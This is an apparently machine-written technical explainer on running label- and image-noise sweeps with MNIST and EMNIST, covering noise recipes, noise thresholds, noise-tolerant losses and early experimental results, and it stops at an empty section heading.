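# Testing learning algorithms on MNIST and EMNIST under controlled noise

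## MNIST, EMNIST and how a noise sweep is run

A noise sweep is a series of training or testing runs that differ only in the amount of corruption added to the data. It measures how quickly a learning algorithm's accuracy falls as noise increases. The experimenter takes a dataset with almost no errors, corrupts a known share of its labels or images, trains the algorithm at each noise level and plots accuracy against that level. One algorithm's accuracy may hold steady until the noise is heavy and then collapse, while another's falls a little at every step. A test at a single noise level cannot distinguish these two patterns.

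Much of this work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a smaller part uses EMNIST, an extension of MNIST that adds letters. Both datasets are nearly error-free before noise is added, so the experimenter knows how much noise the data contain. Both are also small, so hundreds of training runs take little compute.

### The two datasets

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, in greyscale, and belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. The digits come from forms that census employees and high-school students filled in for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A few of the original labels are wrong, but far too few to visibly affect a curve whose noise levels are tens of percentage points apart.

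MNIST is also easy. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *EMNIST* that several groups had passed 99.7% accuracy, a level at which the labels themselves come into doubt, and that MNIST had become more of a check that a system works than a real challenge. This is an advantage in a noise sweep, because a good classifier starts near 100% accuracy and most of the accuracy it then loses is due to the noise.

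EMNIST was their harder alternative. They took all 814,255 characters in NIST's Special Database 19, a larger collection of digits and letters from the same programme, and converted them to MNIST's format. Their procedure blurs each 128-by-128 black-and-white scan slightly, crops it to the character, centres the crop in a square without stretching it, adds a two-pixel border and shrinks the result to 28 by 28 pixels. Code written for MNIST therefore runs on EMNIST with little more than a change in the number of classes. The characters come in six overlapping datasets:

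| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training images | Test images | Equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By_Class | Digits, capitals, lower case | 62 | 697,932 | 116,323 | No |
| By_Merge | The same images, 15 letters merged | 47 | 697,932 | 116,323 | No |
| Balanced | Equal-sized sample of By_Merge | 47 | 112,800 | 18,800 | Yes |
| Letters | Letters only, both cases together | 26 | 124,800 | 20,800 | Yes |
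| Digits | Digits only | 10 | 240,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| MNIST | Digits, same size as the original MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | Yes |

By_Class keeps capital and small letters in separate classes. For fifteen letters, including O, S and X, the two cases have much the same shape, and the conversion makes them harder to tell apart because it enlarges every character to fill the frame, which removes the difference in size between an o and an O. By_Merge puts both cases of these letters into one class, as NIST had suggested. That leaves 47 classes: the ten digits, the 26 capitals and eleven small letters (a, b, d, e, f, g, h, n, q, r and t). *Intelligent Character Recognition of Handwritten Forms with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the same 47 classes for Balanced but gives 3,000 images per class, while the released total works out to 2,800. Merging also helps in a noise sweep, because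 an o filed under O would otherwise act much like a wrong label that nobody had added or counted.

Sources disagree on the size of Letters. In Cohen and colleagues' paper, the table of datasets lists 37 classes and 103,600 images for Letters, but the text describes 26 classes. The released data have 26. The readme that comes with the files, *The EMNIST Dataset* by Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, gives 145,600 characters in 26 balanced classes. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emnist-letters"* and Galilai Group's *EMNIST* page both list 124,800 training and 20,800 test images, which add up to that total. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, still lists 37 classes, with 88,800 training and 14,800 test images. The 37-class figures probably describe the letter part of Balanced, since 103,600 is exactly 37 times 2,800. Anyone running a sweep on Letters should count the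 classes in the downloaded files, because most conversions between noise recipes depend on the number of classes.

EMNIST is harder than MNIST even without noise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier, the simplest kind of network, reached 85.11% on the MNIST-sized digit set but only 55.78% on Letters and 50.93% on Balanced. A much larger network with 10,000 hidden units reached 78.02% on Balanced. Some of the remaining errors come from the handwriting. On Letters, the same type of network confused I with L and G with Q, and it recognized only 65.5% of the Gs, compared with 95.8% of the Os. An EMNIST curve therefore starts lower than an MNIST curve, and it also ends lower, because random guessing scores 10% on the digits, 3.8% on Letters and 2.1% on Balanced. It makes sense to compare each curve with its own noise-free starting point. Published sweeps on EMNIST are far rarer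 than sweeps on MNIST.

### What happens in one training run

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a class. The neural networks in most sweeps compute a probability for every class and pick the largest. The training set is the set of labelled examples that the algorithm uses to adjust the network's parameters. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A validation set is a portion of the training data that the experimenter holds out to check progress and choose settings. In the four EMNIST datasets with equal class sizes, the last part of the training set can serve as the validation set. In the Balanced dataset, this part contains 18,800 images, which leaves 94,000 for training.

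The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the recorded label, and training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, write as −Σ q(k|x) log p(k|x). Here p(k|x) is the probability that the network gives to class k for image x, and q(k|x) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Only the labelled class's term is nonzero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

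The formula uses the recorded label even when it is wrong. Suppose a clear picture of a 3 is labelled 8. A network that correctly gives the 8 a probability of 0.01 incurs a large loss of 4.6, and the next update moves its parameters towards the wrong answer. The number and distribution of wrong labels determine whether these updates cancel out over thousands of images or the network ends up fitting the wrong labels one by one.

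### The steps of a sweep

A sweep begins with the choice of a corruption. Label noise puts wrong labels on intact images. Sample corruption, also called attribute noise, damages the image but leaves its label correct. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of sample corruption in a sweep on MNIST. In replacement noise, each pixel is replaced by a random grey value with probability p. In additive noise, every pixel becomes (1 − p) times its original value plus p times a random one.

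In both versions, the noise level p runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The grid of levels needs to include 0 to give the curve a baseline, and it needs to extend far enough to show where accuracy collapses. With replacement noise, Tahmassebpur and colleagues saw accuracy collapse to the level of guessing only as p approached 1, so a grid that stopped at 0.8 would have missed that collapse.

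The experimenter then corrupts the training data and leaves the test data unchanged. For label noise, it helps to keep the original labels in a separate column, as the protocol in *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a study of memorization, requires. After training, the experimenter can compare the network's predictions on the training images with both sets of labels. High agreement with the wrong labels is direct evidence of memorization, meaning the network has fitted individual errors instead of the pattern that holds across examples.

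The experimenter then trains several networks at each noise level, because both the noise and the starting values of the network's parameters are random. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained 100 networks at every level, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, for 20 epochs. Most studies use far fewer. *Fisher Rank Inflation* uses three random seeds at each of six noise rates, for eighteen runs in all. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, ran each MNIST experiment five times and held out 10% of the training data for validation. Everything except the noise should stay the same across levels, although experimenters disagree about whether to fix settings such as the learning rate or retune them at each level.

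Finally, the experimenter measures clean test accuracy, the accuracy on test images and labels to which no noise was added. The test labels should stay clean because wrong labels cause correct predictions to be marked as errors. Suppose a share η of the MNIST test labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine digits. A classifier with true accuracy a would then score about a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/9. At η = 0.4, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 57%, and nearly all of the apparent decline would come from the wrong labels. Some sweeps do vary the noise in the test images on purpose, to measure performance on damaged input.

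### Kinds of label noise

The noise rate η is the share of training labels that differ from the true label. It does not specify how the errors are distributed, so two training sets with the same η can differ greatly in difficulty.

Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. On MNIST with η = 0.4, a 3 keeps its label with probability 0.6 and is relabeled as each of the other nine digits with probability about 0.044. Few real annotators make mistakes like this, but symmetric noise is simple to produce and is the standard baseline.

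Class-dependent noise has probabilities that vary with the true class but not with the particular image. The usual version on MNIST comes from Patrini and colleagues, who wanted to mimic confusions between similar digits. They turned 2 into 7, 3 into 8, 7 into 1, and 5 and 6 into each other, each with the same probability N. A transition matrix records such a scheme. It has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label, and each cell holds the probability of that label given that class. For the digits 1, 2 and 7 alone, with N = 0.3, it looks like this:

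| True digit | Recorded as 1 | Recorded as 2 | Recorded as 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Every row adds up to 1. Symmetric noise at a rate of 0.3 on the same three classes would put 0.7 in each diagonal cell and 0.15 in each other cell. The flips also change the class sizes. On EMNIST's MNIST-sized digit set, which has 6,000 training images per digit, N = 0.3 leaves about 4,200 images labelled 2 and about 7,800 labelled 1.

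In this scheme, the share of wrong labels in the whole training set is about half of N, because the flips affect only five of the ten digits. A column headed "asymmetric, 60%" therefore describes data in which roughly 30% of the labels are wrong, but the errors are concentrated in those five digits, and most of the 3s are labelled 8. Descriptions of the scheme vary a little. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists the flip from 5 to 6 without its reverse, which would lower the overall rate to 0.4 times N. EMNIST Letters would need a different list of flips, and the confusions between I and L and between G and Q are natural candidates.

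With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the individual image. A hasty 4 with a nearly closed top is more likely to be mislabelled as a 9 than a neat one. A single transition matrix cannot describe this noise because each image has, in effect, its own row of probabilities. Patrini and colleagues called class-dependent noise an approximation of real-world corruption. They thought it most useful when classes are so similar that a non-expert would confuse them whatever the image, as with dog breeds, and noted that little was known about learning under instance-dependent noise.

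### Three recipes that share a name

Papers use "noise", and often the same percentages, for three different ways of producing random label errors. Converting a percentage from one to another requires only the number of classes, K.

The simplest way to add label noise is to replace a label with one of the other classes. If the experimenter does this to 80% of the examples, 80% of the labels are wrong, so the stated noise rate is the true one.

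A common variant redraws the label from all K classes, including the correct one. Some redrawn labels are correct by chance, so a stated rate r gives a true noise rate of r(K − 1)/K. With the ten classes of MNIST, a nominal 80% is really 72%. *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) calls this variant "symm-inc" and the one that excludes the true label "symm-exc". It reports that nominal rates of 10%, 30% and 50% amounted to 9%, 27% and 45% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that also has ten classes. To allow comparison with earlier studies, the paper follows their settings, using symm-exc for its MNIST results and symm-inc for one of its CIFAR-10 tables. Cordeiro and Carneiro give the probability of each label under both variants as η/(C − 1), where η is the stated rate and C is the number of classes, but for redrawing, the probability of each wrong label should be η/C.

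The remaining recipe, from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), keeps every correctly labelled example and adds α randomly labelled ones for each, where α is called the dilution ratio. The extra examples reuse the same images, so with α = 100 each image appears 101 times, once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one. On MNIST, about ten of the random labels are correct by chance, so about 90 of the 101 labels are wrong, a noise rate of about 89%. The general formula is η = α/(1 + α) × (K − 1)/K, the same as for redrawing labels at a rate of α/(1 + α).

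Training sets made by dilution and by redrawing can therefore differ greatly yet have the same noise rate. The table shows each recipe applied to a training set of 60,000 images.

| Recipe | η with 10 classes (MNIST) | η with 26 classes (Letters) | η with 47 classes (Balanced) | Correct labels with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 80% with another class | 80% | 80% | 80% | 12,000 |
| Redraw 80% from all classes | 72% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 16,800 |
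| Add 4 random labels per clean one | 72% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 84,000 |
| Add 100 random labels per clean one | 89.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 660,000 |

At a noise rate of 72%, the diluted training set has five times as many correct labels as the redrawn one, including all 60,000 originals. The gap is wider at 89%, where redrawing would leave only about 6,500 correct labels, fewer than 700 per digit, and dilution would still keep every original label. However, the diluted set would then have just over six million examples, and each epoch would take 101 times as long.

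Rolnick and colleagues noted that in earlier studies, more noise had also meant fewer correct examples. When they separated the two effects, losing correct examples harmed learning more than adding wrong ones. A result at α = 100 is therefore not evidence that a network would still learn if 89% of its labels were replaced, even though both training sets have the same noise rate.

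## What theory predicts about learning from wrong labels

Most of the theory relies on the fact that a learner that finds the most common label for each kind of image will be right as long as the correct label is more common than any other. Even when most images of a handwritten 3 are labeled wrong, 3 is still their most common label, provided that the errors are spread over enough other classes.

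### The noise threshold

Under symmetric noise at rate η with K classes, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and receives each of the other labels with probability η/(K − 1). The true label remains the most frequent as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 90% for the ten classes of MNIST, 96.2% for the 26 classes of EMNIST Letters and 97.9% for the 47 classes of EMNIST Balanced.

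If the wrong labels are spread evenly over only m other classes, the same calculation gives a threshold of m/(m + 1), which is 50% when all the errors go into one class. Patrini and colleagues' digit flips send each affected digit's errors into one class, and the five affected digits reach the threshold when only about 25% of all labels are wrong. An MNIST training set with 30% wrong labels can therefore be past the threshold for five of its digits, while one with 85% wrong labels under symmetric noise is still below it.

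Redrawing labels from all K classes reaches the threshold only if the experimenter redraws every label, because a redrawn label is equally likely to name any class, while the untouched labels still favour the true one. Dilution doesn't reach the threshold either, for the same reason. Even at α = 100 on MNIST, the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by about eleven to ten.

The table shows the average counts for one class under symmetric noise at η = 0.8.

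| Dataset | Training images per class | Correct labels | Labels for each wrong class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 6,000 | 1,200 | 533 | 2.25 |
| EMNIST Letters | 4,800 | 960 | 154 | 6.25 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 2,400 | 480 | 42 | 11.5 |

More classes raise the threshold because the errors are divided among more labels, so each wrong label is much rarer than the correct one. But a learner also needs correct examples to work out what each class looks like. Balanced has 480 per class, compared with 1,200 in MNIST, and it has 47 classes to tell apart instead of ten. At η = 0.95, Balanced is still below its threshold, with 120 correct labels per class and about 50 of each wrong one, but 120 correct examples cover much less of the variety in people's handwriting.

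Chance also matters near the threshold. At η = 0.89, an MNIST class has on average 660 correct labels and 593 of each wrong label. Random variation typically changes this difference of 67 by about 35 in either direction, so in some classes one of the nine wrong labels can outnumber the correct one.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call a problem immune to noise if every image's most probable recorded label is also its most probable true label. They prove that, when every image has one certain true class, a problem is immune exactly when the correct label has the largest probability in each row of the transition matrix. The matrix may differ from image to image, so the result also covers instance-dependent noise.

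Ambiguous images need a stronger condition. Suppose a scrawl is a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 9 with probability 0.45, and annotators record 20% of 4s as 9s but make no other mistakes. The recorded label is then 9 with probability 0.45 + 0.11 = 0.56, so the best guess changes from 4 to 9 even though annotators label 80% of 4s correctly. Zhu and colleagues show that only symmetric noise is guaranteed to leave the best guess unchanged for every possible dataset, though the noise rate may vary between images. This matters more for EMNIST Letters, which has easily confused pairs such as I and L, than for MNIST.

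They also predict an abrupt change at the threshold. Below it, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels, for every input. At the threshold the labels carry no information, and above it the true label becomes the least common one. Their MNIST sweep, described in the next section, puts the turning point at 90%. The 47-class figure for EMNIST was calculated rather than measured.

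### How many examples the noise costs

Below the threshold, the classifier with the lowest error rate on true labels also has the lowest error rate under symmetric noise, but the gap between it and the others is smaller. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the argument for two classes. Let η be the probability that a recorded label is wrong, and R a classifier's error rate on true labels. The classifier disagrees with a recorded label when it is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − η)R, or when it is right and the label is wrong, with probability η(1 − R). Its error rate on noisy labels is the sum, η + (1 − 2η)R.

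Suppose two classifiers have true error rates of 2% and 10%. At η = 0.4, their error rates on noisy labels are 40.4% and 42%. The first classifier still has the lower error rate, but the gap has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 1.6, so the learner needs more examples to detect it.

A theorem by Angluin and Laird, which Diochnos proves in full, says how many. Take a finite set of H candidate classifiers, one of which makes no errors on true labels. Choose the candidate with the fewest disagreements with the noisy training labels. Its true error rate will be below a target τ with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

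2 ln(2H/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²).

A learner that does not know the exact noise rate η must use a known upper bound instead. Noise of 40% multiplies the number of training examples required by 25, and noise of 45% multiplies it by 100.

With K classes and symmetric noise, the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − Kη/(K − 1), which reaches zero at the threshold. At η = 0.8, it is 0.111 for MNIST and 0.183 for EMNIST Balanced. By the same reasoning, learning would require 81 times as many examples as with clean labels on MNIST and 30 times as many on Balanced. These sample sizes are meant to guarantee success in the worst case, and a real classifier may need far fewer examples. Still, the increase explains why accuracy can start to fall well before the threshold when the training set size is fixed.

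The formula is also useful in sweeps. A classifier that gets every true label right still disagrees with a share η of the recorded labels. If a network's training error falls well below η, the experimenter can tell that the network has fitted some wrong labels, even without access to the original ones.

All of this assumes that the errors are random. Diochnos also reproduces a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can change both the images and the labels in a share η of the examples. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below τ once η reaches τ/(1 + τ). To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the share of corrupted examples must stay below about 1%.

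### Losses that keep the same minimizer

The results so far concern learners that choose a classifier by counting its errors. A network cannot train on error counts directly, because a small change in its parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so it minimizes a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. A loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimizes it on noisy labels also minimizes it on clean labels.

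Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a simple sufficient condition, which is that the loss is symmetric. A loss is symmetric if L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) equals the same constant C for every possible output, where L(k) is the loss that the output would incur if the label were k.

The proof takes a few lines. For an image whose true class is y, the expected loss under symmetric noise is

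(1 − η) L(y) + η/(K − 1) × (the sum of L(k) over the wrong classes).

For a symmetric loss, the sum over the wrong classes is C − L(y). Substituting this gives

ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(y).

Averaging over all images turns L(y) into the clean average loss. The noisy average loss is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the clean one. When η < (K − 1)/K, the same threshold as before, the multiplier is positive, so any network that minimizes the clean loss also minimizes the noisy loss.

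Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the ideal output, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The sum is 2 − 2u, where u is the network's probability for the labelled class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the losses over all classes add up to 2K − 2, or 18 on MNIST. At η = 0.8, the noisy loss is 1.6 plus one ninth of the clean loss. A perfect classifier has a noisy loss of 1.6, and one that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a noisy loss of 1.8.

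Cross-entropy fails the condition. With ten classes, if the network outputs 0.1 for every class, the losses for the ten possible labels sum to 23.0. If it outputs 0.99 for one class, with the rest split equally among the others, they sum to 61.2, and the sum grows without limit as the network becomes more certain. Under symmetric noise, cross-entropy therefore penalizes confidence even when the network is right. Squared error also fails the condition, but Ghosh and colleagues show that its sum stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2 for K classes.

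A network trained with cross-entropy can still pick the right class, even though the loss fails the condition. The expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels. At η = 0.8 on MNIST, these are 0.2 for the true digit and 0.089 for each of the others, so the true digit still has the highest probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the noise therefore lowers the network's confidence without reducing its accuracy.

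The difference appears in a finite training set, where each image usually has one label. Raising the predicted probability of a single wrong label from nearly zero to nearly one can reduce that image's cross-entropy by an arbitrarily large amount, but its MAE by at most 2. Training with cross-entropy therefore pushes the network much more strongly to memorize wrong labels.

The guarantee for symmetric losses weakens when the noise is less regular. If each image has its own noise rate but the wrong labels are still spread evenly, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if some network has a clean loss of exactly zero. Otherwise, they show only that a best possible clean loss of ρ may grow to at most ρ/(1 − Kη/(K − 1)), where η is the highest noise rate for any image. At 80% noise and ten classes, this limit is nine times ρ. For class-dependent noise, the guarantee also requires zero clean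 loss, and every wrong label must be less probable than the correct one. They call the zero-loss requirement restrictive, although MAE performed well in their experiments with class-dependent noise.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, widened the family of losses known to tolerate label noise. They require only that when the possible labels have unequal weights, the weighted loss is lowest for an output that puts all its probability on the label with the largest weight. Every symmetric loss has this property, and so do many others. The guarantee covers any noise that leaves each image's true label more likely than any other, again provided that some network can fit the clean data perfectly.

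### Why noise-tolerant losses can train badly

These proofs compare minimizers and do not cover how long training takes to reach one. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the labelled class's score determines how strongly an example changes that score during training. If u is the probability the network gives the labelled class, the size of the slope is 1 − u for cross-entropy and 2u(1 − u) for MAE, so the MAE slope is close to zero when u is close to zero.

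This extra factor of u makes MAE robust, because a label to which the network assigns very low probability has almost no influence. At the start of training, however, the network assigns low probability to every label. The table gives the slopes for an untrained network that gives all labels equal probability.

| Number of classes | Slope for cross-entropy | Slope for MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (MNIST) | 0.90 | 0.18 |
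| 26 (EMNIST Letters) | 0.96 | 0.074 |
| 47 (EMNIST Balanced) | 0.98 | 0.042 |

MAE should therefore be harder to train on EMNIST Balanced than on MNIST, even though EMNIST Balanced has the higher noise threshold. *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023) also attributes the problem with many classes to the scores of an untrained network, which barely overlap the range where MAE has a substantial slope. It proposes adding a bias to the labelled class's score so that the average starting probability of that class is 0.15, regardless of the number of classes.

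The trouble also occurs without noise. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) tested MAE with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. MAE reached only 17% accuracy, compared with 77% for cross-entropy. An older explanation was that MAE treats all examples equally. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) disputes this and finds that MAE emphasizes examples on which the network is moderately sure. That fits the slope 2u(1 − u), which peaks at u = 0.5.

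Zhou and colleagues blamed the symmetry condition itself, which they considered too strict to allow a convex loss. (A convex loss curves upwards everywhere, which makes it easier to minimize.) The 2026 work by Lemire Paquin and colleagues changes this picture. They prove that any loss splits, in only one way up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label. To get the symmetric part, one subtracts from the loss its average over all K classes. For cross-entropy, what remains is

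−(score of the labelled class) + (average score of all classes).

The multi-class unhinged loss is linear in the scores, so it is convex and its slope never vanishes. Under mild assumptions, such as that the loss treats all classes alike, it is the only convex symmetric loss apart from rescaling.

Earlier papers often treated the unhinged loss as equivalent to MAE, but MAE works on probabilities and the unhinged loss on raw scores. A network can lower the unhinged loss without limit by inflating its scores, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues normalize them. They also combine the unhinged loss with MAE in a loss called α-MAE, where α is a mixing weight, not a dilution ratio. α-MAE is still symmetric, and it reached 74% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. MAE's failure on that dataset is therefore a property of MAE, not of symmetric losses in general.

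Hu and Ma (2026) show in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises quickly under two well-known robust losses, then levels off or falls as the network overfits the noise. They conclude that theoretical noise tolerance may not be fully effective in practice.

### Relative signal strength

Real errors cluster on particular images, and a single noise rate hides this. Zhu and colleagues measure the noise image by image instead. For an image x, let t(j) be the probability that its true class is j and r(j) the probability that its recorded label is j. The relative signal strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

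(largest r − r(j)) / (largest t − t(j)),

where 0/0 counts as infinity. It compares the lead of the top class among the recorded labels with its lead among the true ones, and it takes the worst case over the rivals.

Suppose an image is certainly an 8, and its recorded label is 8 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.1. The probability of 8 exceeds that of 3 by 0.3 in the recorded labels and by 1 in the true ones, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio for 5 is 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the recorded label were most often 3, the strength would be 0, because the most likely label would be wrong.

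Symmetric noise multiplies every lead by 1 − Kη/(K − 1), so this factor is the signal strength of every image for which one class is more likely than another. It also appears as the multiplier in the proof for symmetric losses. On MNIST at η = 0.8, the signal strength is 0.111 for all such images.

Now choose a level κ, and let ε be the share of images whose signal strength is κ or less. Zhu and colleagues ask how far a classifier trained on n noisy examples must fall short of the best possible classifier on clean labels. For any learning method, there is a problem with these values of ε and κ on which the expected shortfall is at least

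ε(K − 1)/K + (a constant)/(κ√n).

The term with ε comes from images whose recorded labels contain no information about their true class. The proof constructs a type of image that makes up a share ε of the data and always has the recorded label 1, while its true class could be any of the K. However much data a learner has, it can do no better on these images than guess, and a guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The other term shrinks as n grows, but halving the signal strength quadruples the number of examples the learner needs.

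The upper bound applies to the simplest method, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels and ignores the fact that they are noisy. Its expected shortfall is at most

ε + (16/κ) √((V ln n + 2V ln K + 4)/(2n)).

V is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of models can produce. The bound comes from considering images with low and high signal strength separately. The classifier may get every image with low signal strength wrong, which adds at most ε to the error. On the other images, by the definition of signal strength, the shortfall on true labels is less than 1/κ times the shortfall on noisy labels, which standard learning theory bounds.

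The lower and upper bounds are close. With ten classes and ε = 5%, the part that more data cannot remove is 4.5 percentage points in the lower bound and 5 in the upper. The rest of each bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n), apart from a logarithmic factor and the effect of V. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best that any method can guarantee using only the noisy labels.

This conclusion applies to the worst case, and a method with extra knowledge can do better. If 60% of the 3s are labeled 8, a method that ignores the noise will classify 3s as 8s, but one that knows the transition matrix can work backwards from the label frequencies to recover the 3s.

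### Assumptions that large networks break

The upper bound assumes that the training examples are independent, that the class of models is limited relative to n and contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, and that training exactly minimizes the error count. The finite-sample results of Ghosh and colleagues and of Diochnos rest on similar conditions.

Even for simple models, the bound is too loose to predict an accuracy. With V = 100, K = 10, n = 60,000 and κ = 1 (no noise), it allows a shortfall of up to 183%, and a linear classifier on MNIST images has a V in the thousands. The bounds still show how the shortfall depends on signal strength and sample size.

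Large networks violate the assumption of a limited model class because they can fit even random labels. At η = 0.4, a classifier that labels every image correctly has a training error of 40%, while a network that has memorized the noisy labels has a training error of zero. The theorem requires exact minimization of training error, which would select the memorizing network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not apply to training a large network end to end. They suggest learning the image features without labels and fitting only a simple classifier to the noisy labels, an approach they tested on photographs with real annotation errors.

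In practice, training does not minimize the error count. It follows the gradient of a different loss for a limited number of epochs, which may prevent some of the memorization. Dilution repeats the same images, so the examples are not independent, and n in the theorems cannot include every copy.

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, for instance when two hidden units swap places, but classical consistency proofs assume a single best setting. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026) proves without this assumption that the minimizers approach the set of best settings as the data grow. The proof still assumes independent examples, bounded parameters and exact minimization, but the paper shows only that the slope of the loss is zero at its training algorithm's limit points. The result applies to the distribution that the training data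 come from, so with noisy labels one still needs the threshold argument or a noise-tolerant loss to draw conclusions about the true classes.

Theory suggests two extreme shapes for a noise curve. A learner that pools the labels of many similar images stays accurate until η is close to the threshold, and then its accuracy drops sharply. A learner that copies the label of the most similar training image is right about as often as that label is, so its clean test accuracy falls in a nearly straight line, to roughly 60% at η = 0.4 and 20% at η = 0.8. A network that has memorized its training set behaves more like the copying learner. The degree of resemblance depends on how the network generalizes between training images, which none of these theorems describes.

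## Ordinary training under random label errors

Theory suggests that ordinary training can range from pooling the labels of many similar images to copying the label of the nearest one, and published MNIST sweeps include results close to both extremes. Two studies trained small convolutional networks (which scan the image with learned filters) on the same 60,000 images at a symmetric noise rate of 40%. One reports 98% accuracy on clean test data and the other 74%. Much of the gap probably comes from how long training continued after the networks had learned what the digits look like.

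### Training on diluted data

Rolnick and colleagues ran the best-known early sweep in 2017, diluting MNIST with up to 100 random labels for each correct one (α from 0 to 100). They compared five networks: a perceptron, which connects the pixels directly to the ten classes; three networks with one, two or four hidden layers; and a four-layer convolutional network. Each update averaged the slope of the loss over a batch of 128 examples. At every noise level they tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the best result.

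At α = 100, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while the perceptron fell to about 40%. The networks with hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron but faster than the convolutional network. Larger networks also did better on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where a network with 101 layers kept 85% accuracy at α = 10. If the ability to memorize were the main problem in these runs, the larger networks should have done worse.

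To reach 91%, the network must have combined labels from many images. At α = 100, each image is labeled with its true digit 11 times on average and with every other digit 10 times. This lead of one typically varies by about 4.5 in either direction, so for most images at least one wrong digit is more common than the right one. Over all 6,000 or so images of a digit, the lead grows to about 6,000, while the typical variation grows only to about 350.

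Reusing the same images could have made the task artificially easy or hard. To check, the team trained a network on 2,500 correctly labelled images plus randomly labelled examples drawn either from the same 2,500 images or from the rest of MNIST. The two curves were essentially identical.

A partial reproduction of Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST experiment, posted online in June 2024, covered α = 0, 25 and 50. Larger networks again tolerated more noise, and the best learning rate again fell as noise rose. But accuracy was much lower. At α = 50, most of the networks scored below 60%, compared with the high 80s in the original experiment. The original paper gives no layer widths, number of epochs or stopping rule, so the reproduction used its own settings. It also used a single random seed.

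The reproduction's code also has two faults. It never restores the best epoch, because the comparison that should find that epoch is reversed. It also carries a network's parameters over from one run to the next, so the networks at α = 25 had already trained on clean labels, which, if anything, should have helped them. The reproduction supports the ranking of the networks, but it is weak evidence about their exact accuracies.

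### How many correct labels a network needs

Rolnick and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. To reach 90% on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. With the randomly labelled examples included, the training sets contained 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Accuracy rose steeply up to the critical size and then levelled off. The critical number of correct labels grew slightly faster than linearly with α.

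Sample-size theory predicts nearly the same growth. For a diluted training set, the factor 1 − Kη/(K − 1), which measures how much of the signal survives, equals 1/(1 + α). The total number of examples needed should then grow in proportion to (1 + α)², and the number of correct ones in proportion to 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should multiply the number of correct labels needed by 51/11, or about 4.6, compared with a measured fivefold increase.

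These figures also allow a comparison of diluted training sets with ordinary ones, in which noise replaces correct labels. Replacing 85% of the labels in a 60,000-image training set with wrong ones is equivalent to keeping 3,333 guaranteed correct labels and adding 17 random ones for each. Interpolation between the two measured points suggests that a network would need about 3,400 correct labels to reach 90% at α = 17. An ordinary MNIST training set should therefore be barely large enough at η = 0.85 and much too small at 0.89, where it is equivalent to only 667 guaranteed correct labels plus noise.

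### Random labels on foreign images

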